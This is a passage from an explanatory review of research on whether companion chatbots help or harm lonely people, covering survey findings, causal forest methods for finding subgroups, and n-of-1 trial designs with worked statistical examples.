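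A change of sign like this is easy to confuse with differential susceptibility, because the lines cross in both. Here the lines compare people with and without one chatbot, and they cross at the level of loneliness where the chatbot has no effect. The example shows that this chatbot is bad for lonely people, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a better one.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this pattern in *The AI Amplifier Effect*. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with chatbots, and concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. If so, the same person could benefit when doing well and suffer when doing badly, though interviews can only suggest this pattern, not test it.

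### Compensation or widening inequality

Researchers disagree about how companion chatbots affect lonely and isolated people. Some expect compensation, meaning that chatbots help people with little human company the most. Others expect chatbots to widen the gap between people with many relationships and people with few.

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) that companions could widen the gap between well-connected and isolated people. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they expect well-connected people to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. They think isolated people are more likely to use companions as a substitute for human contact, and may lose social skills through lack of practice.

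The argument has a precedent in research on internet use. In 1998, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they followed up with the same households, most of the harm had disappeared. In a second, larger sample, reported in 2002, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. They called this pattern "rich get richer".

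The 2026 paper is a framework built on existing studies, with no new trial. Much of the evidence SmarterArticles cites to support it is about who uses companions. For instance, in a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika reported loneliness. That doesn't show that Replika harms lonely people more than others. Thirty of the students said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

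#### The Japanese survey

The largest survey in favour of compensation is by Atsushi Nakagomi and colleagues, who analysed answers from more than 14,000 Japanese adults. Chiba University summarised the results in a 2026 press release, *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* ("Using conversational AI companions may raise subjective well-being"). Users of companion apps rated their life satisfaction and happiness 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than non-users did, on scales from 0 to 10, and reported more purpose in life. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching did not differ significantly from non-users.

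Companion use was more strongly associated with higher well-being among lonelier people. The association was strongest among people with a moderate number of friends, and weaker among those with very few or very many. Family ties made little difference. Even taken at face value, the survey supports the idea that companion use compensates for loneliness, but not for having very few friends.

Fewer than 300 of the respondents used companion apps, so the estimates for particular levels of friendship are based on few people. The lower limit of the interval for life satisfaction was 0.003 points, barely above zero. The survey counted only companion apps as companion use, so people who confided in a general-purpose chatbot were probably classed as ordinary AI users. Everyone answered only once, so the survey can't rule out that lonely people who were already coping well were more willing to try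 an app.

#### Older adults in Guangzhou

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* gives the most detailed figures. Lifeng Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, of whom 168 had used AI for company, to share their day or for reassurance in the past three months. They measured loneliness on the three-item UCLA scale, and social ties with a six-question score that runs from 0 to 30. After adjusting for age, income, health, bereavement and other traits, they estimated these averages:

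| Social ties | Loneliness, non-users | Loneliness, users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Among non-users, people at the lower quartile of social ties are 1.32 points lonelier than people at the upper quartile. Among users, the gap is 0.38 points. If AI use caused this difference, it would narrow the gap in loneliness.

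The lower limit of the scale explains part of the pattern. Non-users with weak ties average 3.67 points above the minimum score of 3, and the difference of 1.61 is 44% of that distance. For people with strong ties, the difference is 29%. The interaction is therefore smaller in relative terms, but it remains.

Selection is a bigger worry. The difference of 1.61 points is almost a full SD, about ten times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. Users were better educated than non-users and more confident with smartphones. An isolated 75-year-old who takes up a chatbot may also be more curious and active than one who doesn't. The survey didn't measure this, and such selection could produce the interaction by itself.

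Among the 168 users, those who were more dependent on the AI were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 by averaging answers to questions about, among other things, distress when the AI was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations. Each extra point of dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, while frequency of use had no significant association with loneliness. A two-point difference in dependence would correspond to a 1.5-point difference in loneliness, which is larger than the average gap between users and non-users. But the loneliest users may have become dependent because they were lonely.

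#### Emotional dependence among 666 users

In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) asked whether satisfying chats are associated with more dependence among lonely people. They surveyed 666 users in China, recruited through online communities for AI companions. The dependence scale covered failed attempts to cut down, anxiety without the companion, and preferring the companion to real people.

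People whose chats left them feeling accepted, free and capable scored higher on dependence. This association was stronger among lonelier users (slope of 0.41 in SD units) than among less lonely ones (0.23; interaction β = 0.086, p = 0.005). At first glance, lonely people seem more likely to become dependent on a companion that satisfies them.

This finding about companion dependence is fragile and needs replication because it relies heavily on people outside the main companion apps. Among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion platforms, the interaction fell to 0.057 and was no longer significant (p = 0.083). It was 0.373 among the 83 people who mostly used something else, and a direct test confirmed that the two groups differed. The estimates for Character.AI and the Chinese app Xingye were slightly negative.

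The survey also left out non-users, so it can't show whether using a companion makes lonely people more dependent than others. It relates users' answers about feeling accepted to their answers about dependence, but both concern the same chats and the two sets overlap. For example, agreeing that the companion "really understands me as a person" counted towards dependence, although it sounds much like feeling accepted.

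Liu, Shih and colleagues then replaced loneliness with attachment anxiety, the fear of being rejected or abandoned by people one is close to. The interaction was almost identical (β = 0.084, p = 0.006). Anxiously attached people in the sample also tended to be lonely, so this result adds little independent confirmation, and a developer couldn't tell from these data which of the two traits matters.

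### How far the outcomes explain the disagreement

Some of these results seem to conflict only because the studies measured different outcomes. The Japanese survey measured well-being, the Guangzhou survey measured loneliness, and the study of 666 users measured dependence. An AI companion could make an isolated person feel less lonely this month but also become harder for them to stop using. It could also reduce both their loneliness and their contact with other people. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes a similar trade-off, in which comfort from a chatbot reduces the need for human support, although the evidence came from students who read imagined scenarios.

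The argument that inequality will widen is mainly about human relationships and social skills over years. None of these three surveys measured changes in either, so they don't refute it. The argument doesn't rule out compensation either, because someone can feel better while their social life shrinks.

Differences in the outcomes measured can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. In the Character.AI survey, unlike the Japanese one, companionship use was associated with lower well-being, and there was no significant interaction with network size. The comparison group was other users of the app in the Character.AI survey and people who didn't use AI in the Japanese one. Age is another difference, since everyone in the Guangzhou sample was 60 or older, but that sample alone can't show whether age changes the effect.

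The two sides could also both be right about different products. If isolated people are more sensitive to companions in general, a good companion would narrow the gap between them and well-connected people, and a bad one would widen it. To test this, researchers would have to record people's social ties before assigning them to better and worse companions, then follow their loneliness, dependence and time with other people long enough to see friendships change.

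## Searching for unknown subgroups with causal forests

Every test so far starts with a trait that a researcher chose, such as loneliness or the number of close friends. But a companion chatbot might harm only people who both live alone and tend to ruminate, and a researcher who tested each trait separately could miss much of that harm. Testing every combination isn't practical. Twenty yes-or-no traits make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing only the pairs at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false alarms on average, even if the chatbot affected everyone alike.

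A causal forest automatically searches combinations of traits and estimates the conditional average effect for any set of them. It is worth using when a trial recorded many plausible traits before assignment, combinations of them might matter, and thousands of people took part. A researcher with 300 participants, or with three traits and a good theory about them, will learn more from an ordinary interaction test.

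### Growing one tree

Stefan Wager and Susan Athey introduced causal forests, and with Julie Tibshirani they later developed the version in common use. A forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree divides people into two groups by one trait, then divides those groups again, until the groups are small. A causal tree separates people whom the chatbot affects differently, whereas an ordinary decision tree separates high scores from low ones and so finds predictors of outcome.

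The first step is to remove the part of each person's final score and group assignment that their traits predict. Let m(x) be the expected final score of people with traits x, whichever group they are in, and p(x) their chance of getting the chatbot. The software estimates m(x) with an ordinary forest, leaving out each person's own score when it makes that person's prediction. It then computes two residuals, Y − m(X) for the score and T − p(X) for the assignment. In a trial that assigns people by coin toss, p(x) is 0.5 for everyone, so the assignment residual is +0.5 for chatbot users and −0.5 for controls.

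This table shows eight people from an invented companion trial, with loneliness scores from 3 to 9. The predictions also use traits not shown in the table, such as starting loneliness.

| Person | Lives alone | Ruminates | Chatbot | Final score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 8 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
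| 4 | yes | no | no | 7 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 7 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 4 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The scores of persons 1 and 2 differ by 2 points, but 1 of those points was predictable before the trial began. Without the subtraction, such chance differences could appear in a tree as effects of the chatbot.

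The tree now compares the possible splits. Among the four people who ruminate, the residuals average +0.75 with the chatbot and −0.75 without it, an effect of +1.5. Among the other four, the averages are −1.0 and +1.0, an effect of −2.0. Splitting by living alone gives effects of −1.0 and +0.5. To choose between the splits, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, use this criterion, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and τ₁ and τ₂ their estimated effects:

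criterion = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)² × (τ₁ − τ₂)²

| Split | Effect if yes | Effect if no | Difference | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruminates | +1.5 | −2.0 | 3.5 | 0.25 × 12.25 = 3.06 |
| Lives alone | −1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.56 |

The tree splits on rumination. The first factor in the criterion discourages lopsided splits, whose smaller group would give a very noisy estimate. This factor is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.01 when 1,000 people are split into 10 and 990. For a trait with many values, such as age, the tree tries many cut-offs. The widely used software package grf replaces this criterion with a faster approximation.

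Because the tree chose the split with the largest apparent difference, part of that difference is probably luck. An honest tree uses one set of people to choose the splits and a separate set to estimate the effects. Suppose we divide eight more participants by the same split, and the estimated effect is +0.6 for those who ruminate and −0.4 for those who don't. The honest tree keeps the split but uses these smaller estimates.

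### From many trees to one person's estimate

A single tree changes a lot if a few participants are replaced, so the software grows hundreds or thousands of trees. Each uses a random subsample of the participants and usually considers only a random selection of traits at each split.

To estimate the effect for a new person with traits x, the software finds the final group, or leaf, that the person would land in on each tree. The participants from the estimation sample in that leaf split the tree's weight equally. Suppose a forest has three trees, and a participant shares the new person's leaf on two of them. If those leaves hold four and five participants, the participant's weight is the average of 1/4, 1/5 and 0, which is 0.15. Participants who often share a leaf with the new person get a lot of weight, and most others get little or none.

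With αᵢ(x) as participant i's weight, the estimated effect at x is:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) (Tᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x) (Tᵢ − p(Xᵢ))²

This is the slope from a weighted regression of the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. If the four people in the table who ruminate each had a weight of one quarter and everyone else had a weight of zero, the numerator would be 0.375 and the denominator 0.25, giving an estimate of +1.5, the same as the difference in means.

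### When honesty costs accuracy

Most software makes trees honest by default, but Hou and Fernández-Loría argue against this. An honest tree uses only half its data to choose splits, so it more often splits on a trait that doesn't matter. Suppose a chatbot helps people with one trait by 0.4 SD and harms everyone else by 0.4 SD, and each tree makes a single split. If honest trees split on that trait 60% of the time and otherwise estimate effects of about zero, their average estimate of the harm is 0.24 SD. Trees that use all the data both to choose splits and to estimate effects might split on the trait 80% of the time and overestimate its effect by a tenth. Their average estimate would be about 0.35 SD, which is closer to the true 0.4.

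Hou and Fernández-Loría compared causal forests with and without honesty on 7,500 simulated trials, each with 4,802 people and 58 traits. They set aside 496 trials in which neither kind of forest could detect that effects varied. In about three-quarters of the rest, forests without honesty estimated effects more accurately. Where effects varied most relative to the noise, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to do as well. In the tenth of trials with the weakest signal, honest forests did better and needed about 7% less data for the same accuracy. Forests without honesty made the worst errors, in trials where honest forests were the better choice.

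Their argument therefore applies when effects vary a lot, the sample is large enough to detect this variation, and the aim is an accurate estimate for each kind of person. They accept that honesty may still be preferable for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

Companion trials probably have a weak signal. Hou and Fernández-Loría measure the signal as the variance of the conditional effects divided by the variance of the noise. If a companion's effects varied between kinds of people with an SD of 0.1, the ratio would be about 0.01. Honest estimation is the safer choice when the signal is this weak and the first task is to find out whether effects vary at all. Hou and Fernández-Loría doubt that a forest is the right tool for very weak signals.

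### Checking the forest on people it hasn't seen

A causal forest always produces a range of estimates, even when the chatbot affects everyone equally. The investigator therefore needs to grow it on some participants and check its predictions on the others. Suppose a trial gives these results for the held-out half of its participants, ranked by predicted effect on loneliness (in SD), with the people expected to fare worst at the top.

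| Quarter | Predicted effect | Estimated effect | Estimated effect in this quarter and those above | Excess over everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Second | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Third | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −0.45 | −0.20 | +0.05 | 0 |

The third column is the easiest check to understand. Its effects fall steadily from the first quarter to the fourth, in the order the forest predicted, but the investigator would still need confidence intervals to rule out chance.

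The calibration test asks whether the predicted differences are the right size. It fits this equation, where τ̄ is the average prediction:

Y − m(X) = β₁ τ̄ (T − p(X)) + β₂ (τ̂(X) − τ̄) (T − p(X)) + error

If β₁ is 1, the forest predicts the average effect correctly. If β₂ is 1, the differences it predicts between people are accurate on average, and if β₂ is 0, they are uncorrelated with the real differences. In the table, β₂ would be about 0.5, because the real differences are roughly half as large as predicted.

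Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues proposed the rank-weighted average treatment effect, which uses only the order of the predictions. For each share q of people at the top of the ranking, the investigator subtracts everyone's average effect from the average effect in that share, as in the table's last column. Averaging these differences over all values of q gives the AUTOC, or area under the targeting operator characteristic curve. It is about 0.12 with the four values in the table, and would be around zero for a useless ranking. The AUTOC gives most weight to the people at the very top, so it suits a search for a small group who fare much worse than others. The Qini coefficient, another version of the measure, gives more weight to larger shares and suits effects that vary gradually across the whole sample.

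The best linear projection describes how the effect changes with a few chosen traits. The investigator first corrects each person's predicted effect using their actual outcome, because regressing the uncorrected predictions on the traits would describe only the forest. In a trial that assigns people by coin toss, the correction takes the person's actual score minus the forest's forecast of it, doubles the difference, and adds the result for a chatbot user or subtracts it for a control. One person's corrected figure is extremely noisy, but the average over a group estimates the group's average effect. Regressing the corrected figures on, say, age and loneliness shows how much the effect changes with each while holding the other constant.

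#### All four checks on one trial

*Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening* (Klee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2025) used all these checks on a German trial of 946 people who had screened positive for depression online. The researchers had randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, standard feedback or feedback tailored to their symptoms. On average, neither kind of feedback changed depression six months later. Klee and colleagues grew a forest of 2,000 trees on half the participants to check whether feedback had still helped or harmed some groups. Their method follows a tutorial, *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024).

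The ranking did no better than chance. The AUTOC was −0.48 for standard feedback (95% confidence interval −1.62 to 0.67) and 0.06 for tailored feedback (−1.21 to 1.33). In the calibration test, the predictions did not significantly outperform a simple average. Tailored feedback seemed to help people in the second most favourable quarter of the ranking but not those in the most favourable one, where a working ranking would show the largest benefit.

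In the best linear projection, standard feedback had a worse effect on people who believed more strongly that treatment could help them (0.47 points per point of belief, p = 0.03). Klee and colleagues fitted this projection to the same half of the data they used to grow the forest, using traits that forest had ranked highest, so the p-value is too low.

The null result doesn't show that everyone responded alike. In the held-out half, the average effect of standard feedback had a standard error of 0.55 points on a 27-point depression scale. The standard error for a quarter of those people would be about 1.1 points, so the check could reliably detect a difference between the effects in the top and bottom quarters only if it were at least about 4.4 points. That is more than the standard deviation of participants' starting scores.

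### Why the most important trait may not matter

Software usually ranks traits by "variable importance", a count of how often the trees split on each trait, with early splits counting more. There are several problems with treating the top trait as the reason people respond differently, as readers tend to do.

A causal forest ranks traits by importance even when the effects don't vary, because its trees have to split on something. Klee and colleagues could list the most important traits in a trial where they detected no variation in effects. The ranking also favours traits with many values. Age can be split at dozens of points and living alone at only one, so age has more chances to produce a large difference by luck.

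Related traits can also stand in for one another. Suppose rumination is what makes a chatbot harmful, but the trial measured rumination with two vague questions and neuroticism with twelve good ones. Trees might split mostly on neuroticism, although changing it without changing rumination would not affect the harm. In Klee and colleagues' trial, the top four traits included both total anxiety and one item from the same anxiety questionnaire, about trouble relaxing. In the linear projection, the coefficient was 0.00 for the total and 1.60 for the single item, and the latter was not significant.

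Variable importance can suggest which traits to measure carefully in the next trial, but it doesn't show whether people with more of a trait fare better or worse. To learn whether a trait causes the difference, the investigator would need to change it experimentally.

### How forests go wrong

The most common problem is having too few people. If an investigator grows the forest on half of a sample of N people and checks it on the other half, the check can reliably detect a gap between the top and bottom quarters only if it is at least about 22.4/√N standard deviations.

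| People in the trial | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 400 | 1.12 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.71 SD |
| 2,000 | 0.50 SD |
| 8,000 | 0.25 SD |
| 12,000 | 0.20 SD |

These figures assume two equal groups and no adjustment for starting scores. An investigator can reduce the gaps by almost a third by rotating the held-out part, so that everyone's data is used to test a forest grown without it. Even then, a trial of 400 people could detect only differences far larger than any average effect in the companion trials. In a small trial, predictions often vary widely between people even though the calibration coefficient is near zero or has a very wide confidence interval.

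Noisy questionnaires also make subgroups harder to find. If only 70% of the variation in a loneliness score reflects real differences between people, a trial needs about 1.4 times as many participants to detect that loneliness changes the effect of AI use. The loneliness scale can also create a false subgroup, because people who start at the lowest score can't show any improvement. An investigator should therefore check whether nearly all the people predicted not to benefit started at that score.

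Dropout can also make a subgroup appear to benefit when it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on 200 lonely people, half of them assigned to it. In each half, 40 people would end the study with a score of 8 and 60 with a score of 6, where higher is worse, for an average of 6.8. If 20 of the 40 who feel worse quit the chatbot group and nobody quits the control group, the remaining chatbot users average 6.5. The forest would then find a benefit of 0.3 points among lonely people. One way to detect this is to grow a second forest with study completion as the outcome. If assignment to the chatbot affected completion most in the same subgroup that appears to benefit, the apparent benefit is suspect.

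With survey data, hidden confounding is a worse problem because the checks detect only chance findings, so a forest can pass them all and still be wrong. In the earlier invented survey, recent losses made isolated users 0.8 points lonelier than isolated non-users, although the chatbot had no effect. A forest without data on losses would split on isolation, and the held-out half would confirm the split because it has the same bias. Rerunning the forest on a negative control outcome, such as loneliness before people started using chatbots, can expose the bias.

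Results can also change with the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. If different people rank at the top under two seeds, the forest may have too few trees, and adding more usually helps. More trees won't help if the result depends on which participants were in the held-out half. An investigator should therefore repeat the division many times and report how much the results vary, because trying twenty seeds and publishing only one can mean selecting a lucky result.

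### Bayesian forests and meta-learners

Bayesian additive regression trees predict the outcome by adding up many small trees. The investigator predicts each person's score with and without the chatbot and subtracts one from the other. A Bayesian causal forest uses separate trees for the expected score and for the effect. It pulls the estimated effects strongly towards a common value, so they differ between people only where the data support it. This suits trials with weak signals. Both methods can give a probability, such as an 80% chance that the effect on a certain kind of user is harmful, but that figure depends on the assumptions built into the model.

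Meta-learners turn any prediction method into an estimator of effects. An S-learner fits one model with chatbot use as an input and may ignore that input if its effect is small. A T-learner fits separate models for chatbot users and controls, so unrelated errors in the two models can look like differences in effect. An R-learner subtracts the predictable parts, as a causal forest does. Researchers who assign whole schools or clinics to a chatbot need versions that account for similarities among people in the same school or clinic. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Li, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) describes several. The same held-out checks apply to all these methods.

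### Two searches that found little beyond age and familiarity

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people wrote a story about their own life after a policy failure while an AI suggested the next words. One experiment was about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). The researchers compared how close the risk felt after this writing with how close it felt after reading a professional's story or writing with the AI about something unrelated. They registered the causal forest analysis in advance, but used it partly to explore moderators they had not predicted.

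Only familiarity with the issue remained significant after correction for the number of traits. In the first experiment, the story made the risk feel closer by 0.80 SD on average compared with unrelated writing, and this effect was 0.36 SD smaller for each additional SD of familiarity. The researchers had already predicted this pattern and found it by dividing people into less and more familiar groups, so the forest confirmed a known moderator without establishing a new one.

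Age deserves more attention than the corrected results suggest. Its coefficient in the first experiment was −0.21 (p = 0.010), which was not significant after correction. The second experiment found the same coefficient (p = 0.015). If we treat the first experiment as the search and the second as the test, age held up fairly well. Personal distress held up less well. It was associated with a smaller effect in the first experiment and a larger one in the second, though the two experiments used different comparators.

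Pooling trials is another way to get enough people. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, combined four trials of two antidepressants, duloxetine and vortioxetine. They estimated conditional effects within each trial, using regression, causal forests or Bayesian trees, then combined the results for each kind of patient. They found no strong evidence that the difference between the drugs varied with patients' traits, though it may have varied with age.

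Brantner and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which give a range for the likely effect on a certain kind of patient in a new setting, such as another hospital. These intervals allow for differences between trials as well as uncertainty within them. In an invented example, four companion trials give a pooled effect of −0.10 SD for widowed people over 70, with a standard error of 0.05, and the true effect varies between trials with an SD of 0.08. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.00. A standard formula gives a prediction interval of −0.51 to +0.31 for a fifth setting. It is this wide partly because four trials allow only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between trials.

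Companion trials would be harder to pool because their comparators differ, whereas these drug trials all compared the same two drugs. The method also requires every kind of person in the new setting to have had some chance of being in the trials, so it can't produce estimates for people in crisis if every trial excluded them.

### Companion trials

Nobody appears to have published a causal forest analysis of a companion trial.

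The most similar trial tested Mindsurf, a therapeutic app rather than a companion, whose AI agent uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, randomly gave half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women access to it. Access improved mental health by 0.29 SD over six months and made the women feel less isolated. Angelucci and colleagues report that the women with the largest gains were not the heaviest users. This comparison has to rely on predicted gains, because nobody can observe an individual's gain. The team recorded personality, stress, self-efficacy and other traits beforehand, which would suit a causal forest, but a trial of this size could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.5 SD between the top and bottom quarters.

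The French trial of daily personal conversations is a better candidate. Its plan doesn't include a forest, but Fréget and colleagues promise to publish their code and de-identified data, so other researchers could fit one. With 12,365 people, they could detect a gap of about 0.20 SD between the top and bottom quarters if everyone finished, and a smaller gap after adjusting for starting scores. The baseline survey covered age, household, education, remote work, meals eaten alone, time with friends and earlier use of AI for emotional support. The plan lists no measure of rumination, neuroticism or attachment anxiety, so researchers could detect differences by those traits only through measured traits that correlate with them.

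## Measuring the effect in one person

Even a perfect causal forest would estimate only the average effect among people with the same measured traits, and some of them, like Carla in the six-user example, may respond in the opposite way. To learn how a chatbot affects one person, an investigator has to run an experiment on that person.

An n-of-1 trial switches one person back and forth between two conditions, in random order, and measures the outcome throughout. It estimates the average difference between the person's outcomes in the two conditions, though it can't reveal both potential outcomes for any single week. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, count more than 2,000 patients in published trials since Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University began promoting the design in the 1980s. Some of these trials test whether to stop a treatment, for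 example by comparing periods with and without beta-blockers in people with heart failure, and a companion user might similarly ask whether to stop using the companion.

### A trial for one companion user

Iris, a hypothetical user, talks to a companion every evening and suspects that its affectionate manner makes her lonelier. For 12 weeks she switches between ordinary use and a plainer setting, in which the same model still chats and helps but doesn't seek a relationship, much like the colder models in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The weeks are grouped into six pairs, with one week of each setting per pair and the order decided by a coin toss. Every evening, before she opens the app, Iris rates her loneliness from 0 to 100.

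The coin toss protects against trends. If Iris's loneliness were falling by a point a week because spring was coming, and ordinary use always came first, the trend alone would make her loneliness one point higher in the ordinary week of every pair. With a random order, the trend raises the difference in some pairs and lowers it in others.

Iris rates her loneliness before chatting because a rating just afterwards would mostly measure the brief relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. The periods last a week because a chat can improve mood without reducing loneliness later, as in the UBC student trial. A trial that switched settings every day and asked only about mood could make a companion seem to help someone whose loneliness it doesn't change.

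Effects can also last into the next period, which researchers call carryover. If half of a 4-point rise lasts through the following week, a plainer week right after an ordinary one scores 2 points too high, and the two weeks differ by 2 points instead of 4. Such carryover tends to hide real effects. The usual remedy is a washout, a gap without treatment that lets the earlier effect fade. A washout doesn't suit Iris well, because a week without a companion could itself affect her loneliness. The investigator could instead ignore the first few days of each week, an option De Carvalho and colleagues also describe. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* suggests varying the length of the periods at random.

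Ratings from neighbouring days also tend to be similar, since someone who is lonely on Monday is likely to be lonely on Tuesday. If each rating correlates at 0.5 with the next day's, and the correlation fades steadily after that, seven daily ratings contain about as much information as three independent ones. Treating Iris's 84 ratings as independent would therefore make the result look too precise. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which 84% of medical n-of-1 trials ignored this correlation.

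The simplest solution is to average each week's ratings and compare the two weeks in each pair. With at least 50 or so measurements, the investigator can fit a regression to the daily ratings instead:

loneliness on day t = a + bT + gt + u, where u = r × (the previous day's u) + e

T is 1 on days of ordinary use and 0 on plainer days, so b is the effect on Iris. g is the trend per day, r is the correlation between neighbouring days, and e is new random variation.

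### What 12 weeks can show

| Pair | First week | Ordinary | Plainer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 52 | 46 | +6 |
| 2 | Plainer | 47 | 51 | −4 |
| 3 | Plainer | 58 | 45 | +13 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 44 | 51 | −7 |
| 5 | Plainer | 54 | 43 | +11 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 49 | 44 | +5 |
| Mean | | 50.7 | 46.7 | +4 |

Iris is 4 points lonelier on average in the ordinary weeks. The differences between paired weeks have an SD of 8 points, so the standard error is 8/√6, or 3.3. With only six pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from −4.4 to 12.4. The ordinary setting may be making Iris much lonelier or somewhat less lonely.

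The coin tosses allow a second check that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. If the setting made no difference to any week's score, a different toss would only have reversed the sign of that pair's difference. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and 20 of them would give an average difference of at least 4 points in either direction, so p = 0.31. With five pairs, the p-value couldn't fall below 0.06 even if the person were lonelier in the ordinary week of every pair.

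Iris would need more than 30 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. That would mean switching back and forth for over a year, which few people would put up with.

### Borrowing information from other users

Other people's results can make the estimate for Iris more precise. Suppose earlier trials have shown that the ordinary setting raises loneliness by 1 point on average, and that individual effects vary around that average with an SD of 3. An effect of 4 points would be on the high side for this population, and luck could easily have produced it in six pairs. The best estimate therefore lies between 1 and 4, at a point that depends on how noisy Iris's own result is:

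- weight on her own result = 3² / (3² + 8²/6) = 9 / 19.7 = 0.46
- combined estimate = 1 + 0.46 × (4 − 1) = 2.4 points

Combining Iris's trial result with the population figures pulls extreme results towards the average, so statisticians call it shrinkage. The combined estimate has an SD of 2.2 points, which gives roughly an 86% chance that the ordinary setting makes Iris lonelier than the plainer one. Before the trial, the chance based on the population figures alone was 63%. But the 86% includes trivially small harm, and the chance that the setting adds more than 2 points to her loneliness score is only 57%.

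These probabilities assume that individual effects follow a bell curve and that the SD of 8 is accurate, which six pairs can't establish. They also assume that Iris resembles the people in the earlier trials. If she is far more attached to her companion than they were, shrinkage could pull her estimate towards the wrong average.

### Estimating how much people differ

A series of n-of-1 trials can supply the population figures. Suppose 200 people each complete six pairs of weeks. The average difference varies from person to person, partly because the setting affects people differently and partly because six pairs give a noisy estimate. The investigator can estimate the noise from how much each person's differences vary across pairs, then subtract it. If the 200 averages have a variance of 19.7 and noise accounts for 10.7, the individual effects have a variance of 9, which gives the SD of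 3.

With 200 people, the 95% interval for that SD would run from about 2.2 to 3.6. With 30 people it would run from 0 to about 4.4, so the investigator couldn't rule out that everyone responds alike. *Comparison of Bayesian Networks, G-estimation and linear models* notes that researchers can also combine a series like this with ordinary randomised trials.

Even with a good series, counting the individual estimates gives a misleading picture of the population. In this example, the three ways of describing the same people are:

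| | SD | More than 5 points lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| True individual effects | 3.0 | 9% |
| Unadjusted results | 4.4 | 18% |
| Shrunken estimates | 2.0 | 2% |

The unadjusted results exaggerate the spread of effects because they include noise. The shrunken estimates understate it because shrinkage produces the best guess for each person by pulling the estimates closer together. Investigators should instead calculate population shares from the estimated mean and SD of the effects. The choice can matter as much with real data. In *Heterogeneity within high-risk trajectories*, which followed changes in college students' mental health, switching to shrunken estimates reduced the share of high-risk students classed as not responding or getting worse from 18% to under 2%.

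### Person-specific studies of social media

Patti Valkenburg helped bring the idea of differential susceptibility into media research. She and her colleagues have spent years estimating how social media affects individual teenagers. They survey each teenager many times but don't randomise their social media use.

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds up to six times a day for a week how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, passive use, such as reading messages or viewing posts, was not significantly associated with happiness. But 46% of the teenagers felt happier when they had used social media passively, 10% felt less happy, and for 44% the association was negligible (between −0.10 and 0.10).

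*Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes a larger study in which 387 teenagers could each answer up to 126 surveys over three weeks. Browsing was negatively associated with well-being for 20% of them, positively for another 20%, and negligibly for 60%. The share with a negative association is double the earlier figure, but the two aren't comparable because the researchers had halved the cut-off to 0.05.

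#### The objection and the reply

Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the data from the 63 teenagers. They treated an association as meaningful if it reached 0.14 points on the seven-point happiness scale. Only one teenager's association was clearly beyond that limit once they allowed for uncertainty. The other 62 results were inconclusive, so they don't show that social media made no difference to those teenagers.

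Vuorre and colleagues then estimated population shares from the model's mean and SD:

| | Positive | Negligible | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Reanalysis | 53% | 24% | 23% |
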